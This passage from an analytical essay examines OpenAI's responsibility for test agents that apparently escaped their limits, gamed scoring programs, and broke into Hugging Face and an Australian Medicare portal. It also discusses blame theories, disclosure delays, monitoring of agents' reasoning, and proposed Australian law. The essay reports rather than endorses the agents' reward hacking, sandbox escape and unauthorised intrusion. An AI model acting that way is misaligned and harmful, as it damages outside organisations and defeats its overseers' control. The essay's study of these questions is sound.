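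After 12 August, OpenAI knew what its agent had done, but it took 29 days to tell Services Australia, which could repair the portal but did not know what had happened. That delay is harder to excuse than the 54 days before it, because OpenAI was itself unaware of the agent's actions for most or all of that earlier period.

### What OpenAI could foresee

AI systems have cheated for as long as people have trained them on scores. OpenAI's summary describes a program from about a decade ago that repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing its boat race. The company could therefore expect agents to look for ways round a difficult test, and it gave them tasks they might not have been able to do honestly. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July incident.

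By late May OpenAI had a more specific warning. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. This showed that agents were ignoring the limits OpenAI had set, which was a good reason to watch any agent that could reach other people's computers. The warning did not point directly to the Medicare breach about three weeks later, since the Medicare agent was doing research on the internet as part of its task.

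The decision to resume testing in July is the hardest to defend. On 4 July, agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The company opened a security investigation the next day, repaired the service, and restarted the tests. The leaders of that investigation did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it in May. This is the problem of many hands, as at Boeing, where the people deciding what to tell the regulator did not know about a test pilot's slow response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs.

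In its defence, OpenAI had tested the isolated environments and did not know that they could fail as they did. But it already ran programs that read agents' written reasoning and flag suspicious plans, and it did not use them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A day is ample time to stop a test, so OpenAI could have met the timing condition implied by Norbert Wiener's argument.

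After 20 July OpenAI could no longer claim to be surprised. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that in early October the company told an Australian parliamentary hearing about another hack the week before, this time involving the state of New South Wales. OpenAI had alerted the state within 48 hours, which was a great improvement in disclosure, but the new precautions had not prevented another hack.

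### The responsibility gap

If the agents chose to break in, and nobody at OpenAI chose or foresaw it, it may seem that nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of this argument in 2004. He started from the common view that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, this usually makes the operator responsible when the machine works as the manufacturer described, and the manufacturer responsible when it does not.

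A learning machine changes the rules it follows as it gains experience. Its maker cannot predict the new rules and its operator may be unable to inspect them, so neither has the knowledge and control that blame requires. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of blame cannot close.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considered three candidates for blame:

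1. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The more its decisions are its own, the less they are the programmers', just as parents are not to blame for what their grown-up children do.
2. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but his orders did not determine which people it would attack.
3. The machine made the decision, but nobody can punish it, because it cannot suffer.

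Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

Matthias's argument fits the Medicare breach better than the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody could have predicted that a question about medical spending would end with a test file on an Australian government server. But OpenAI did not need to predict the victim to be responsible. We blame somebody who throws bricks off a roof without looking, even though he cannot predict whom he will hit. OpenAI had also given up some of the control it lacked, since it could have run its monitoring programs on the July tests.

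Sparrow's argument loses some of its force here because OpenAI was both the programmer and the officer, so it could not pass the risk to a customer by issuing a warning. His third point, that the machine itself cannot be held responsible, seems right. OpenAI's records include messages from agents that declined to join the attack, one of which called it "clearly unethical". A system that can write this may look like something we could blame when it behaves worse. But OpenAI locked away the model mainly behind the attack as a precaution, and it would be odd to call that a punishment. Arthur Samuel would have said that the agents' intentions were subsidiary to the goal their makers had set them. The agents' preoccupation with the scoring program supports this view, although OpenAI did not intend the break-in.

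### Blame for running the test

The simplest reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that a creator can be to blame for running an unpredictable machine without being to blame for every particular thing it does. The drunk driver in the earlier example is to blame in this way, and so is the man on the roof. Blame depends on whether it was reasonable to start or continue, given what people knew.

By this standard, OpenAI was clearly at fault in July. It had seen agents escape their limits, it resumed the tests within days of a security incident, and it left out protections it used elsewhere. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. Some tests must omit these protections to find out what a model can do without them, but such tests need stronger containment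 and closer monitoring, and OpenAI had not provided enough of either.

The case against OpenAI's conduct in June is weaker. The company had a recent warning but, as far as the published record shows, had not yet seen an agent attack another organisation. OpenAI was probably careless to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet unmonitored, but many careful engineers might have made the same mistake.

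This kind of blame depends partly on luck. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes and that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A company that ran equally risky tests and happened to harm nobody owes no compensation, but it made the same mistake as OpenAI and has the same reason to change. OpenAI is not excused because the risk was common, since that makes it harder for any company to plead ignorance.

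In *AI responsibility gap: not new, inexistent, unproblematic* (2025), the philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas argues that AI raises no kind of worry about responsibility that older technologies did not. These two events mostly support him. People have long kept animals, stored explosives and dammed rivers without being able to predict exactly what an escape, explosion or flood would do.

### Liability without fault

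In the 1860s a mill owner named John Rylands had a reservoir built over disused mine shafts that he did not know about. Water burst through them and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had hired competent contractors and had not been careless himself. In 1868 the House of Lords made him pay anyway, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped. The case established one of the best-known English rules about such things.

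Under a similar rule for AI agents, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage even if nobody there was to blame. Matthias's gap in blame would remain, but the victims would not bear the cost. Having to pay for harm to others would also give companies a financial reason to run risky tests more safely. Such a rule is far from universal. Australia's High Court absorbed the reservoir rule into the ordinary law of negligence in 1994, so a victim there would generally have to show that somebody failed to take care.

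Liability without fault has a weakness here, which is that the victim may never find out. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Suppose that a breach costs the victim $2 million, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of somebody else discovering it. A company that reports the breach pays $2 million. If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay

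0.1 × ($2 million + *F*),

where *F* is the penalty for concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if *F* is more than $18 million. These figures are invented, but they show that liability on its own could encourage silence. It needs a duty to report, with a heavy penalty for ignoring it.

Some philosophers think people can close a responsibility gap by accepting responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a commander could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener objected in 2022 to accepting blame beforehand, but argued that people can make themselves answerable afterwards, which means they owe the victims an explanation and a response. Kwon did something like this in Sydney on 6 October when he apologised and said that OpenAI "should have handled our responsibilities better", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI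 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). But people who are responsible for a lot should not be able to choose how much of it they accept, and Kwon's apology added to a responsibility that OpenAI already had.

### Several people and several kinds of responsibility

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that includes more than blame. We can ask somebody to explain herself, judge what her conduct shows about her, demand that she repair the damage, or expect her to do better. If one of these is inappropriate, another may still be appropriate. For example, an engineer who rewarded the agents for high scores may deserve little blame for the attack, but we can fairly ask her to help explain it and to change the rewards.

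In the same year, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the responsibility gap is really four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | The two events |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Small for Hugging Face, larger for Medicare |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others what the machine did | Small, because OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning |
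| Public accountability | Explanations that citizens can demand from those with power | Large, because the public depended on what OpenAI and the government chose to release |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to carry them out | Large in May, when a warning did not reach the people who needed it |

They did not make the judgements in the last column. Their remedy is to design the machine and the organisation around it so that the machine responds to people's reasons, and at least some of those people understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. OpenAI fell short of the second requirement in July, when the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not understand what the agents had been doing.

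On this view, responsibility is shared by the people who chose what the training rewarded, those who left the monitors off, the team that saw the first signs, and the executives who set the rules for reporting problems. The rewards matter because OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during one training run, which then reinforced them. People decided what to reward and how closely to check it, though nobody wrote an instruction to cheat.

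Services Australia also bears some responsibility, because it ran an ageing portal with a serious weakness and read its tip-off inbox once a day. But it owed better security to the Australian public, not to OpenAI, and the portal's weakness did not give outsiders permission to enter.

Tigard's flexibility is risky because, if an apology and a promise count as taking responsibility, a company may get away with offering only those. A parliamentary hearing should therefore be the first step in holding OpenAI responsible, followed by repairs and compensation where somebody has suffered a loss.

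### What OpenAI owed to outsiders

Hugging Face and Services Australia never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests. Such tests may benefit the public, since it is better to learn that a model can attack computers before releasing it than afterwards. Brake tests also benefit the public, but a carmaker has to run them on a closed track. OpenAI's first duty was therefore to confine the risk to its own systems, and to delay any test it could not contain.

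OpenAI also had a duty to tell the victims. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to the organisations affected, and Information Age quotes him as saying that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company had informed more than 100 organisations by October. But a short warning would have been enough for Services Australia to take the portal offline, as it did five days after the email. If a criminal had a 1 per cent chance each week of finding the same weakness, 29 days of silence exposed the portal to an unjustified risk of about 4 per cent.

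The case for delaying public announcements is stronger, because publicity about an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. Services Australia itself planned to ask OpenAI not to comment publicly without agreement. That risk largely disappeared once the portal was offline, and Albanese spoke nine days later.

A third incident makes the delay look less isolated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but that denial does not cover executives. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company accepted that its disclosure practices "need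 to expand" and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard explains some confusion about what to publish, but it hardly explains a failure to tell a website's owner that agents had taken it over.

OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the Medicare breach, which could probably have gone unnoticed. The government then repaired or replaced the insecure portal, but OpenAI deserves no credit for that because nobody had sent the agent to look for weaknesses.

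### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have occurred. It paused some training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. It also separated risky work more strictly from the internet. OpenAI now requires monitoring programs to read the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests where the models can use tools. In training, it also rewards agents for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely.

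For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff at Knight Capital instead looked for the cause while the losses grew. Thirty minutes would have been quick enough in July, when the warning signs came more than a day ahead, but it may be too slow for an agent that needs only ten minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut the work down automatically.

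At the hearing Kwon said that OpenAI would notify victims immediately and was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. The review was costing more than $500,000 a day. We have only OpenAI's own account of most of these changes, and outsiders cannot yet tell how well the company follows them. It would help if, as METR wants, companies logged such incidents systematically and had independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own findings.

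### Investigations and proposed laws

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to the public. A spokesperson confirmed this on 30 September (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* points out that the investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot have been a response to the attack. Capelouto and Gold (2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*) expected formal demands for information within weeks. At the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation of the law (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

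The Australian Federal Police said in early November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* also reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Laws against hacking generally require that somebody intended the access or knew about it, so a responsibility gap can arise in law when an agent gains access that nobody intended or knew about.

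On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but published neither the review's findings nor the full report (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026)). Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, which OpenAI supports. Another is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

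The proposed offence would put the first reply to Matthias into law. Prosecutors would have to show only that the company's precautions were inadequate, not that anyone there intended or predicted a particular break-in. Under it, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend its decision to resume testing in July, but easier to defend what it did before the Medicare breach. The recommendations do not yet create a new duty or set a starting date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to bring AI legislation to parliament in 2027.
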